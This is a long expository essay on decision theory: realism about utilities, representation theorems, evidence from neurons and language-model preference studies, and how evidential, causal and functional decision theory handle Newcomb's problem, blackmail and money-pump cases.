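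Zynda concludes that an agent who can be represented as having subjective probabilities doesn't necessarily have them. Some philosophers use representation theorems to argue that rational degrees of belief obey the laws of probability, and he thinks this argument is incomplete. Its defenders could give up realism, hold that only comparisons such as "a strike is less likely than not" are meaningful, or appeal to other grounds, such as simplicity, for calling the probabilistic description the true one.

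If we kept only the comparisons, p and b would be equivalent, since they put events in the same order. Meacham and Weisberg think this discards too much information. Someone choosing between a prize if 2 + 2 = 4 and the same prize if George W. Bush is an alien will choose at once. If the choice is between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien, she will have to think. Part of the explanation is that the gap in likelihood is enormous in the first case and tiny in the second, and a ranking can't express the size of a gap.

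### Six descriptions of one traveller

Edward Elliott's undated draft *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* looks for a better way to tell whether a new representation describes the same psychology differently or attributes a different psychology to the agent. It sets out six representations of a single agent, and the table applies them to the traveller. Elliott doesn't specify some of the numbers, so the squares and the even odds in the last two rows are only examples.

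| Representation | Number for "no strike" | How to combine it with utility | Flight | Train |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | p = 0.72 | Multiply, then add | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Additive | 10p = 7.2 | Multiply, then add | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| Affine | 9p + 1 = 7.48 | Multiply, subtract the utility, then add | 6.48 | 6.30 |
| Multiplicative | 10ᵖ = 5.25 | Raise to the power of the utility, then multiply | 5.25 | 5.01 |
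| Rank-dependent | p² = 0.52 | Buchak's formula, with r(x) = √x | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| State-dependent | 0.5 | Multiply, then add, with utilities that vary by state | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The multiplicative version works because multiplying powers of ten adds their exponents. Each act's value is 10 raised to the power of its expected utility, so the acts stay in the same order. In the rank-dependent version, squaring distorts the probabilities and the risk function r undoes the distortion. In the state-dependent version, the traveller gives a strike a probability of 0.5, and her utilities compensate for the change in probability. Oslo is worth 0.7 × 0.72/0.5 = 1.008 to her if there is no strike and 0.7 × 0.28/0.5 = 0.392 if there is one.

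A constructivist will see six notations for one set of preferences. Elliott calls the opposite extreme *numerical realism*, the view that at most one set of numbers correctly describes an agent's beliefs. He thinks Alan Hájek assumes this in his reply to Zynda, where Hájek dismisses the affine numbers because they break the probability axioms. Elliott objects that the axioms apply to functions, and a belief isn't a function. He suspects that a belief is a pattern of connections between neurons, which we identify by its role in relation to evidence and behaviour. Even if one description of it breaks the axioms, another might satisfy them.

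*Scalar realists* accept the additive version as well as the standard one. Multiplying every probability by 10 doesn't change the agent's preferences, even if the utilities and the formula stay the same. Decision theorists already use this reasoning to conclude that the zero and unit of utility are conventions.

Elliott, whose own view is *structural realism*, also accepts the affine and multiplicative versions. He compares belief with length. If we join a two-metre plank to a three-metre plank, we add their lengths to get five metres. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, and multiply 100 by 1,000 to get 100,000. This would be inconvenient but not false, and we would have to rewrite any law that involves length. Under Hooke's law, the force needed to stretch a spring is its stiffness times the distance stretched. Since 10⁰ = 1, putting the new numbers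 into the old formula would imply a force on a spring that nobody has stretched. Changing the formula along with the numbers leaves the physics as it was. The affine and multiplicative rules likewise change the expected utility formula to fit the new numbers, which leaves the theory as it was.

This comparison also counts against the suggestion that only features common to every description are real. Only one of the two ways of recording length uses addition, but it would be odd to conclude from this that one plank can't be twice as long as another.

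To keep structural realism from collapsing into constructivism, Elliott needs a test stricter than sameness of preferences. He asks for a one-to-one translation between two decision theories that meets these conditions:

- It translates beliefs and utilities separately, so that any permitted beliefs can still occur with any permitted utilities.
- It works value by value, so that equal values in one theory always become equal values in the other.
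- It leaves the resulting preferences unchanged.

Replacing p with 10ᵖ passes, since every event with probability 0.72 gets 5.25 and the utilities don't change. The state-dependent version fails because Oslo's single utility of 0.7 becomes two utilities, 1.008 and 0.392, and no function can map 0.7 to both. The theory behind this version also permits preferences that the standard theory forbids, such as preferring Rome to Oslo in one state and Oslo to Rome in another.

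In the rank-dependent version, r is usually taken to describe the agent's attitude to risk, so a traveller with r(x) = √x differs from a risk-neutral one, even if distorted beliefs cancel the effect of r. We could instead say that the distorted beliefs and r together make up what the standard theory calls her degree of belief. But then the rank-dependent version describes one particular way of having that degree of belief, and so contains more information than the standard version.

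Elliott's test still relies on judgement as well as mathematics to separate notation from psychology. To compare theories with different ingredients, we have to decide which parts of one correspond to which parts of the other. Elliott places no formal limits on that choice because he doesn't want to exclude legitimate possibilities in advance. Artificial correspondences might make other versions come out equivalent, but he sets them aside as formal curiosities, which seems reasonable.

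Even a realist like Elliott doesn't have to believe that the traveller calculates expected utilities. Elliott notes that the theory describes a relationship between her beliefs, utilities and preferences, and that multiplying and then adding is "just one way" to produce it. Clara's method of exchanging slips of paper is another. Her exchange rate for Oslo is a distinct part of her that affects every choice involving Oslo, and she can combine it with any set of probabilities. Dan's book of verdicts has no such part. Realism gives a reason to say that Dan lacks utilities even though his choices match Ada's, but it doesn't require Ada or Clara to use a particular algorithm.

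### What representation theorems can't establish

In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley complains that decision theorists rarely separate justifying claims about rational belief and desire from measuring beliefs and desires. Meacham and Weisberg argue that representation theorems can neither define degrees of belief and utilities nor justify the advice to maximise expected utility, because representing something in a certain way doesn't make it so. For example, we can represent a cash machine as a hard-working bank teller, but it isn't one.

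One proposal is that the numbers in the theorem describe the beliefs and desires people actually have. This would require people to satisfy the axioms, which they often don't. Many will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by saying that the grocery bargain gives them extra pleasure. But if we count every habit, bias and impulse as part of utility, then utility is just what remains of preference after we subtract belief, and the claim that people maximise it is trivial.

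A defender of the proposal could say instead that the numbers are approximately right. Meacham and Weisberg reply that psychologists have equally general theories that predict choices better, such as cumulative prospect theory. The defender could also say that the numbers *would* be right if people's preferences satisfied the axioms. But creatures could come to satisfy the axioms in many ways, and we have never met any that do. Meacham and Weisberg compare this with claiming that perfect utilitarians would have no bodily desires, which nothing we have observed supports or refutes.

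The remaining option is to define "utility" as the function that the theorem proves to exist. The advice to maximise expected utility then adds nothing to the axioms, just as it adds nothing on the constructivist view.

The attempt to justify maximisation runs into the same difficulty. If rational preferences must satisfy the axioms, then a rational agent can be represented as a maximiser, but it doesn't follow that she must maximise the expectation of her own utilities. In Meacham and Weisberg's example, Jones would maximise his expected utility by drinking the aged whisky in front of him, but he prefers to pour it down the sink. He still satisfies every axiom as long as his preferences match those of some possible maximiser, perhaps one who disapproves of drinking.

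David Christensen tried to close this gap for beliefs by adding a norm. If you think a strike is less likely than not, you ought to prefer winning a prize if there is no strike to winning the same prize if there is one. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this doesn't single out probabilities either, because any numbers that put events in the same order, such as Zynda's 9p + 1, satisfy the norm equally well.

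Some of this criticism doesn't apply to the ideal agent described in the footnote. The shoppers show that ordinary people aren't maximisers, but nobody assumed they were. The whisky example does apply, since Jones's preferences could be flawless. Even for a perfect agent, Savage's theorem couldn't reveal every belief. Elliott's 2017 paper notes that the theorem assigns probabilities only to sets of states, so it doesn't represent how likely the agent thinks she is to perform an act she is considering.

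### Deriving preferences from dominance

If the theorems can't justify maximisation, a realist needs another argument for it. In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) takes the agent's probabilities and utilities as given and works out from them what she ought to prefer.

He begins with dominance, the principle that the agent should prefer one act to another if it gives a better outcome in every state. Dominance leaves most pairs of acts unranked, so he adds principles about when she should be indifferent. She should be indifferent between two acts if we can match up their states, preserving probabilities, so that they give the same outcomes in matching states. For example, a prize if a fair coin lands heads is as good as the same prize if it lands tails. She should also be indifferent to *trade-offs*, which make an act better by some amount in one set of states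 and worse by the same amount in an equally probable set.

To see how these principles recover expected utility, suppose someone draws a card whose suit is equally likely to be any of the four. A ticket is worth 4 units of utility if the card is a heart, a diamond or a club, and nothing if it is a spade. The alternative is a guaranteed 2 units. We can change the ticket one trade-off at a time:

| Step | Heart | Diamond | Club | Spade |
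|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ticket | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Move 1 from heart to spade | 3 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Move 1 from diamond to spade | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Move 1 from club to spade | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The agent should be indifferent at every step, and the last ticket dominates the guaranteed 2 units, so she should also prefer the original ticket to the 2 units. Easwaran proves that dominance and trade-offs together imply that the agent should prefer the act with the higher expected utility whenever the two acts depend on the same states, their utilities have upper and lower limits, and we can divide any event of positive probability into less probable ones.

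The method also ranks some gambles that expected utility can't. In the St Petersburg game, a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize is 2ⁿ units of utility if this takes n tosses. The expected utility is infinite, and it stays infinite if we add a separate coin toss that adds 3 units for heads and subtracts 1 for tails, so the standard formula can't rank the two games. But if we move 1.5 units from heads to tails, the extra toss adds 1.5 units for heads and 0.5 for tails, so the game with the extra toss dominates the game without it.

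Easwaran's version of dominance has to be strict. Suppose a thin dart lands at random on a line. By a trade-off, a bet that pays nothing anywhere is equivalent to one that pays 1 on the left half, including the midpoint, and loses 1 on the right. A second trade-off adds 1 on the right half and subtracts 1 on the left, but counts the midpoint as part of the right half. The result is a bet that pays 2 at the midpoint and nothing elsewhere. The agent should therefore be indifferent between the first and last bets, even though the last is never worse and is better at one point.

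This derivation gives the advice to maximise expected utility substance again, because it now concerns utilities the agent already has. But the principle of trade-offs assumes much of what critics of expected utility deny. The cautious agent with r(p) = p² values the original ticket at 0.75² × 4 = 2.25 units and the last one at 3, so she isn't indifferent to the trade-offs that connect them. Easwaran suggests that a modified principle might accommodate her. His approach has the advantage that she could reject this step and keep the rest.

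He also assumes that differences in utility are meaningful, so it makes sense to move one unit from hearts to spades. He declines to say what in the agent's psychology makes them meaningful, and concedes that the answer may lead back to representation theorems. A realist would like to find the answer by examining the agent.

### The search for stored utilities

In 2006 Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad published recordings from more than 900 neurons in two monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex, a part of the brain just above the eyes. The monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. If a monkey was as likely to choose one drop of its favourite juice as three drops of the other, the experimenters treated a drop of the favourite as three times as valuable. The activity of some neurons varied with the value, measured this way, of one of the juices on offer. The activity of others varied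 with the value of the juice the monkey chose, and that of a third group only with which juice it chose. The activity of these neurons didn't depend on the side of the screen where an offer appeared or the direction in which the monkey moved its eyes to choose it.

These results seem to support realism, because they suggest that the brain puts different goods on a common scale before it selects a movement. Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued against this reading in 2021, in *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)*. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with the values that experimenters estimate in particular tasks. But experimenters infer those values from the choices themselves, and many choices may follow rules of thumb that need no common scale. Hayden and Niv propose that animals may learn directly what to do in each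 situation, without first learning what each option is worth.

A signal can follow value without being a utility. Suppose Dan replaces his book with a list of the 66 lotteries, ordered from worst to best. An observer who recorded where his finger stopped would find a signal that closely followed expected utility, because lotteries with higher expected utility appear further down the list. The signal would even help to cause his choices. But the list only ranks the lotteries and doesn't represent how much he likes Oslo.

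Language models are easier to examine than monkeys because researchers can record all of a model's internal activity and ask it thousands of questions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied 23 models, 18 of them open-source. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked each model which of two it would prefer, allowing only the answers "A" and "B". They asked about each pair repeatedly, in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They used an adaptive procedure to select the most informative pairs instead of asking about all 124,750 pairs.

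They then fitted a *Thurstonian model*, named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random quantity with a mean μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ turns the result into a probability using the bell curve. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. If the means are equal, it should choose each half the time.

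Larger models fitted this pattern better. Mazeika and colleagues also checked random sets of three outcomes for cycles in the models' preferences. Cycles appeared less than 1% of the time in the largest models, compared with 25% for random answers. They conclude that coherent value systems emerge as models grow.

The low rate of cycles is impressive, but some of the coherence may come from the method. A model that always answers "A" will choose each outcome half the time once the experimenters average over both orders, so it will look indifferent when it is ignoring the question. Mazeika and colleagues interpret the larger models' greater decisiveness as a sign of completeness, but an agent with complete preferences can be indifferent between many things, and someone who can't compare a Fabergé egg with her wedding album will still name one if she has to pick. Choices between guaranteed outcomes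 also can't test independence, which concerns lotteries. Andrews regards the claim of coherence as contested because of later studies.

All of this evidence comes from models' answers, and a constructivist can accept it without believing that anything inside the model corresponds to the fitted numbers. Mazeika and colleagues make the stronger claim that models use internal structures to rank outcomes and make choices. To support it, they trained *linear probes*, which predict an outcome's utility from a weighted sum of the model's internal activity. The probes were more accurate for larger models.

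A successful probe shows that the model's activity contains information about what it will choose, but not that the model uses this information in choosing. The activity might represent how pleasant people usually find an outcome, which would help predict the model's answers even if something else produced them.

Changing the signal would be a better test. If it is a utility, raising it for the parrot should make the model more likely to choose the parrot over each of the other outcomes, by about as much as the Thurstonian formula predicts. The change should also affect choices between lotteries in proportion to the parrot's probability. Passing would be strong evidence against a table of memorised verdicts. But Clara, who never calculates an expected utility, would pass a similar test if someone altered her exchange rate for Oslo.

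## The view that the puzzles come from evaluating acts, not from preferences

Constructivists and realists disagree about what Ada's utilities are, but they agree that those utilities rank lotteries. To choose between acts, an agent also needs a *rule for evaluating acts*, which assigns each available act a lottery over outcomes. Soares and Fallenstein trace the puzzles of decision theory to this rule. If they are right, we should expect the puzzles to remain however an agent's preferences are encoded.

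### One formula, three probabilities

A student in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* is deciding whether to study for an exam. These are her utilities:

| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Doesn't study | 5 | −2 |

She notices that not studying gives a better result in each column, concludes that it dominates studying, and doesn't study. But her chance of passing depends on whether she studies. If it is 90% when she studies and 20% when she doesn't, studying has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 8 = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6. Her mistake was in the lotteries she attached to her acts, not in her utilities.

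The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a formula for the expected utility of an act A that fits several rival theories:

EU(A) = P_A(o₁)·U(o₁) + P_A(o₂)·U(o₂) + …

Here P_A(o) is the probability of the outcome o on the supposition that the agent performs A. But we can suppose things in different ways. Suppose that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we ask what would have happened, the likely answer is that Hitler would have used them. If we instead add the supposition to everything we know about the war, including that he never used any, we conclude that something must have stopped him.

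The main theories differ in what they put in the place of P_A:

- *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) uses the ordinary conditional probability, P(o | A) = P(A and o) / P(A). This is how confident the agent should be of the outcome on learning that she performs A.
- *Causal decision theory* (CDT) uses the probability that o would result if she performed A. In Savage's version, we list states of the world that her act can't affect, and add up the probabilities of those in which A leads to o.
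- *Functional decision theory* (FDT) uses the probability that o would result if her *decision function* returned A. The function is the abstract rule that she carries out in deciding, and other people or machines may carry it out too.

According to *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, every main version of CDT except Brian Skyrms's has been explicitly about what *would* happen, and Skyrms accepts a restatement of his version in those terms.

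FDT is the newest of the three. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set it out in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), where they define it by analogy with CDT but replace causal dependence with *subjunctive dependence*, which also connects things that share a decision function. For example, two calculators running the same program will show the same answer to a sum, although neither affects the other. Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence, but correlation alone is not enough to establish it.

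The three theories agree in most everyday decisions, but they can disagree when an act is evidence about something it doesn't cause. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, sets out the disagreement between EDT and CDT without saying what utility is, because under both theories a rational agent maximises expected utility on any of the usual interpretations of utility.

### Newcomb's problem

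The physicist William Newcomb invented the most famous of these cases in 1960. A player sees a transparent box containing £1,000 and an opaque blue box. She can take only the blue box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Last night a predictor scanned her brain. He put £1,000,000 in the blue box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. His predictions about other players have almost always been correct. She wants only money and values every pound equally.

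| | £1,000,000 in the blue box | Blue box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Takes both | £1,001,000 | £1,000 |

Suppose she is 95% confident that the prediction is correct. An evidentialist, as followers of EDT are known, calculates:

EU(blue box) = 0.95 × 1,000,000 + 0.05 × 0 = 950,000

EU(both) = 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000

A causalist, who follows CDT, points out that nothing the player does now can change what is in the box. Let x be the probability that the million is there:

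EU(blue box) = x × 1,000,000

EU(both) = x × 1,001,000 + (1 − x) × 1,000 = x × 1,000,000 + 1,000

So two-boxing is better by £1,000, whatever the value of x. Under FDT, the answer depends on what the scan detects. If it detects what the player's decision function will return, the contents of the box depend on that function, and the calculation is the same as the evidentialist's.

One-boxing has the higher evidential expected utility whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

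Causalists and evidentialists can have the same preferences over lotteries. Given a choice between a ticket with a 95% chance of £1,000,000 and one with a 5% chance of £1,001,000 and otherwise £1,000, both would take the first. But the causalist denies that one-boxing and two-boxing in Newcomb's problem amount to these tickets. The VNM theorem can't settle this disagreement, because it starts from lotteries and has no acts in it.

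FDT and EDT disagree in a medical example. In the 1950s, tobacco companies suggested that smoking doesn't cause cancer, and that a gene causes both cancer and the desire to smoke. Suppose someone believes this. Smoking adds 1 to her utility and cancer subtracts 10. She thinks her chance of having cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she doesn't. Under EDT, smoking has an expected utility of 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7, and abstaining has an expected utility of 0.2 × (−10) = −2, so she should abstain. Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking makes her better off by 1 whether or not she has the gene. FDT also recommends smoking, since her genes don't depend on what her decision function returns.

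Evidentialists reply with the *tickle defence*. If the gene works by causing a desire to smoke, she can already feel whether she has it. Once she takes that into account, lighting a cigarette gives her no further evidence about her genes, and EDT also favours smoking. The defence works less well against Newcomb's problem, where the predictor tracks the choice itself.

### An exact copy and a blackmailer

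In a Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein consider a deterministic agent that plays once against an exact copy of itself and knows that it is doing so. The agent receives:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Agent defects | 3 | 1 |

Under CDT, the copy's choice is fixed, and the agent assigns some probability p to the copy cooperating. Cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so the agent should defect. Under EDT, the agent's act is conclusive evidence about the copy's, so the agent compares 2 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, and cooperates. Under FDT, the agent also cooperates, because a single function determines both acts. The agent needn't care about the copy's payoff to cooperate.

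Soares and Fallenstein favor cooperation. They object that the causalist's calculation gives weight to impossible situations in which one copy cooperates and the other defects. Many decision theorists still defend defection, because the agent would do better by defecting whatever the copy did. The same issue, discussed below, arises when the opponent only resembles the agent.

One-boxing and cooperation both make EDT look attractive. Soares and Fallenstein designed *Evidential Blackmail* to show what is wrong with it. An automated trader thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that will cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who can predict the trader perfectly, finds out whether there is a scandal. He sends a message asking for $100 million in just two situations:

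- there is no scandal, and he predicts that the trader will pay if it gets the message;
- there is a scandal, and he predicts that the trader will refuse.

The message explains all this but doesn't say which situation has arisen.

An evidentialist trader that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million, whereas if it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays. But paying can't prevent the scandal, which has either happened or not. A causalist trader refuses because it sees that paying just costs it $100 million.

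The expected losses before any message arrives are further apart. A trader that would pay gets the message whenever there is no scandal, and loses $150 million without a message when there is one:

0.996 × 100 + 0.004 × 150 = $100.2 million

A trader that would refuse gets the message only if there is a scandal:

0.004 × 150 = $0.6 million

Both traders face the same risk of scandal. The evidentialist loses an extra $99.6 million on average because its willingness to pay attracts the message. FDT favours refusing to pay because the trader's decision function affects the message but not the scandal.

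| Problem | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Blue box only | Both boxes | Blue box only |
| Smoking gene, without the tickle defence | Abstain | Smoke | Smoke |
| Exact copy | Cooperate | Defect | Cooperate |
| Evidential Blackmail | Pay | Refuse | Refuse |

Within each row, the utilities are the same under all three theories. This is good evidence that a utility function alone doesn't determine the best act. It is weaker evidence that preferences have nothing to do with the puzzles, because every row assumes an agent with orderly preferences over money or payoffs.

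### Optimization targets

Soares and Fallenstein conclude that maximising expected utility identifies the best act only when paired with a method for working out what would happen under each act. They call a set of preferences combined with such a method an *optimization target*.

To show that the target can move while the preferences stay still, they imagine a CDT agent that is able to rewrite its own decision procedure:

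1. At time 1, the agent has a chance to rewrite itself.
2. At time 2, someone copies it.
3. At time 3, the agent and its copy each have a chance to rewrite themselves.
4. At time 4, they play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other.

At time 1, the agent's rewriting itself to cooperate will cause both later agents to cooperate, which gives it 2 instead of 1, so CDT favours the change. At time 3 the copy already exists, and nothing the agent does to itself will affect what the copy does. If the agent hasn't changed itself by then, CDT favours staying as it is and defecting. The agent has the same preferences throughout, but changing itself has different causal consequences once the copy is separate.

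Soares and Fallenstein argue that a CDT agent able to rewrite itself would repair only part of this fault. At any given moment, CDT gives the agent reason to become one that does well in Newcomb-like problems that start later, but not to do better in problems that have already started, such as one in which a predictor has already copied the agent.

They also consider *policy selection*, in which the agent chooses and then follows a complete plan for responding to whatever it may observe. An evidentialist trader that chose a policy before hearing from the researcher would compare $100.2 million with $0.6 million and decide to refuse. When the message came, it would still refuse instead of recalculating. This changes only what the agent evaluates, not its utilities for money.

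CDT's verdict can shift even within a single deliberation. In another example from *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a player must take one of three boxes after a good predictor has filled them according to the choice he expects:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Takes green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Takes transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

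If she starts by thinking all three predictions equally likely, red is worth £103.33 on average and the other two are worth £100. But as she leans towards red, she should become confident that the predictor expected red, which makes green better. As she leans towards green, the transparent box becomes better. Her preferences over money don't change.

Each theory also leaves part of the supposition unexplained. A deterministic agent that knew enough about itself would give probability 0 to every act it won't perform, and P(o | A) is undefined when P(A) is 0. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi have argued that people shouldn't assign any probabilities to acts they are still deciding about. Adding a little uncertainty can make matters worse. In an example from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent will almost certainly choose badly, and will choose well only if cosmic rays disturb its circuits. Choosing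 well would therefore be evidence that it has been damaged and should pay for a reset.

To apply CDT, someone has to decide which part of the world counts as "the act". This is hard if an agent is spread over several machines, or if thinking about some acts makes its hardware overheat. To apply FDT, the agent has to consider what would follow if its decision function returned something it doesn't return. If the function is mathematical, this is like asking what would follow if 7 were even. Nobody has a generally accepted account of how to answer such questions, and knowing an agent's utilities more exactly wouldn't provide one.

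### Whether the two-boxer chose well

One-boxers usually leave with £1,000,000 and two-boxers with £1,000, so one-boxers ask their opponents, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causalists answer that the two-boxer chose correctly but was offered less. If the blue box contains the million, the choice is between £1,000,000 and £1,001,000, and if it is empty, the choice is between nothing and £1,000. Two-boxing gets everything available in either case. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares one-boxers with business-class passengers, who are richer than other passengers but didn't become rich by flying business class.

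Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, makes the point with a case he calls Bluecomb. An observer puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he judges that the player has blue eyes. Blue-eyed players who take one box become much richer than green-eyed players who take two, but taking one box is still a mistake, since it gives up $1,000. Wells thinks the same is true in Newcomb's problem, with some feature of the brain in place of blue eyes.

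A one-boxer can reply that the player in Bluecomb already knows the colour of her eyes. Her choice tells her nothing more about it, so EDT also favours two-boxing there. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the predictor responds to how she decides. The two sides disagree about whether that makes her responsible for the contents of the box, so the analogy will mainly persuade people who already think it doesn't.

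Causalists also appeal to an imagined friend of the player who knows what is in the blue box and wants her to have as much money as possible. The friend will advise taking both boxes whether or not the million is there, so the player can work out the advice without hearing it. The evidentialist must explain why she would ignore this advice, and even why she would pay to avoid finding out what the friend knows. With a predictor who is right 90% of the time, Wells calculates that an evidentialist would pay up to $799,000 not to look inside the box before choosing, because she would take both boxes after looking.

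Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, treats the disagreement as a question about experimental design. If we test *acts*, we hold the prediction fixed and find that taking both boxes always yields an extra thousand. If we test *decision theories*, we give each theory to different players, let the predictor examine the players, and find that those whose theories favour taking one box end up richer. Both results are correct. Greene therefore regards the argument over how to define expected utility as a distraction, and thinks someone could favour one-boxing while using only causal notions.

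He also denies that winning the million vindicates EDT. If both boxes are transparent and the predictor fills them in the same way, an evidentialist who sees the million will take the extra thousand, as a causalist would. The predictor foresees this, so both usually find only the thousand. Players who would leave the thousand behind even when they could see the million usually get the million. A theory whose followers succeed in general must therefore differ from both EDT and CDT. Whether success is the right test remains an open question, and *On Functional Decision Theory* rejects FDT's answer in Newcomb's problem on this point, holding that the players who end up with a million chose irrationally.

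### What the representation theorems assume about acts

Some other representation theorems are about acts. One of them, Savage's, doesn't settle whether CDT or EDT is the right rule. It gives each state one probability, which stays the same whichever act the agent considers, so the states must be independent of the acts. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* explains that requiring the acts to have no *influence* on the states leads to CDT, while requiring them to be no *evidence* about the states leads to EDT.

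In Newcomb's problem we can get either answer from the same formula. If the states are "million in the box" and "box empty", two-boxing wins. But we could also describe the states like this:

| | Prediction correct (95%) | Prediction wrong (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the blue box | £1,000,000 | £0 |
| Takes both | £1,000 | £1,001,000 |

Now neither act dominates the other, and the expected utilities are the evidentialist's 950,000 and 51,000. A causalist will object that these states are not independent of the acts in the sense that matters. If the predictor expected one-boxing, for instance, the player can make him wrong by taking both boxes. This may be a good objection, but it comes from a view about causation, not from Savage's theorem.

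Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT, dispensed with the division into acts, states and outcomes. In his theory an agent has preferences among propositions, and "I take one box" is a proposition like any other. For any set of possibilities S₁, S₂, … of which exactly one is true, the utility of a proposition A is

U(A) = U(A and S₁)·P(S₁ | A) + U(A and S₂)·P(S₂ | A) + …

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the representation theorem for preferences of this kind. The theorem suits EDT because Jeffrey's formula makes an act's utility equal to its evidential expected utility. Evidentialists can then say that they always choose the most desirable act, while causalists must say that rational people sometimes choose a less desirable one. But "desirable" here means something like "good news", and causalists never claimed that people should choose the act that would be the best news. The formula includes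 conditional probabilities from the start, so a theorem about it can't give an independent reason to use them.

The theorem also determines less about the agent than the VNM theorem does. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, Jeffrey allows transformations that change probabilities and utilities together. Suppose an agent thinks a strike is 50% likely, with a utility of −1 for a strike and 1 for no strike. We could instead give a strike a probability of 25% and a utility of −2, and give no strike a probability of 75% and a utility of ⅔. The average is 0 either way. This transformation multiplies each proposition's probability by 1 + U/2, where U is its utility, and divides its utility by the same amount. If every utility is above −2, the order of the propositions doesn't change. Jeffrey's formula also still works, whereas Zynda's example in the previous section needed a new formula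 for combining beliefs with utilities.

In 1999 James Joyce, a defender of CDT, proved a theorem that covers both CDT and EDT. It concerns preferences and beliefs under a supposition, and leaves open what kind of supposition that is. If we read it as learning that the act takes place, we get EDT, and if we read it as bringing the act about, we get CDT, so the theorem can't be used to choose between them.

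A constructivist might wonder whether the choice of rule is a fact about an agent. Someone who takes only the blue box could be an evidentialist who cares only about money, or a causalist who would give up more than £1,000 for the satisfaction of leaving the transparent box alone. We can tell them apart by offering the same boxes after a coin toss has determined their contents. The evidentialist will take both, and the causalist will still leave the £1,000. As with the Allais choices, what we can infer from the choices depends on which differences in outcome we allow.

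### Losing money with perfectly good preferences

In Newcomb-like problems, an agent whose preferences satisfy every VNM axiom can still follow a dominated plan.

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller with two boxes, each costing $1. A buyer may purchase one box or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and both think her prediction is 75% likely to be right. Whichever box he buys therefore has a 25% chance of containing $3, so he should expect to lose $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

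A causalist buys one anyway. The seller has left at most one box empty, so before choosing, the causalist must think that one of the boxes is at least 50% likely to contain $3. Buying that box has a causal expected utility of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50. Once he has paid, he will agree with the seller that the box is probably empty.

They then turn this into a certain loss. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The causalist foresees that he will buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it. He therefore pays the $0.20, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers.

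The seller needs only a slight advantage over guessing, so causalists can't answer the argument just by saying that nobody can predict them so well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put any amount between $2 and about $2.22 in the boxes and still profit from a causalist. He could choose a box by tossing a coin, if he had one whose result she couldn't predict, but according to CDT, tossing it is never strictly better than buying the box he thinks is more likely to be full. The seller could also watch for coin tosses and empty both boxes if she sees one. If the causalist is a computer program whose code she has read, it may have no way to make its choice unpredictable to her.

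Another defence is that choices made at different times needn't agree. Before the scan in Newcomb's problem, a causalist would pay to commit herself to one-boxing, since this would cause the predictor to fill the box. Afterwards she would two-box. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that this change has a reason, since she can no longer influence the box after the scan. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer disagrees with his later self only because CDT treats the present choice differently from future ones.

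Two repairs would change CDT without touching the buyer's utilities:

- He could use several probability distributions instead of one, and judge each purchase by the distribution that is worst for it. He would then buy neither box, and would still two-box in Newcomb's problem.
- He could follow the policy he would have chosen at the start. He would refuse to pay on Monday, but he would still buy a box if Tuesday's sale were the only decision.

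The policy repair also has the odd consequence that a seemingly irrelevant earlier decision can change which policy is best. Suppose a player decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. Her first decision comes before the scan, so the best policy is to one-box. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision would come after the scan, and the best policy would be to two-box.

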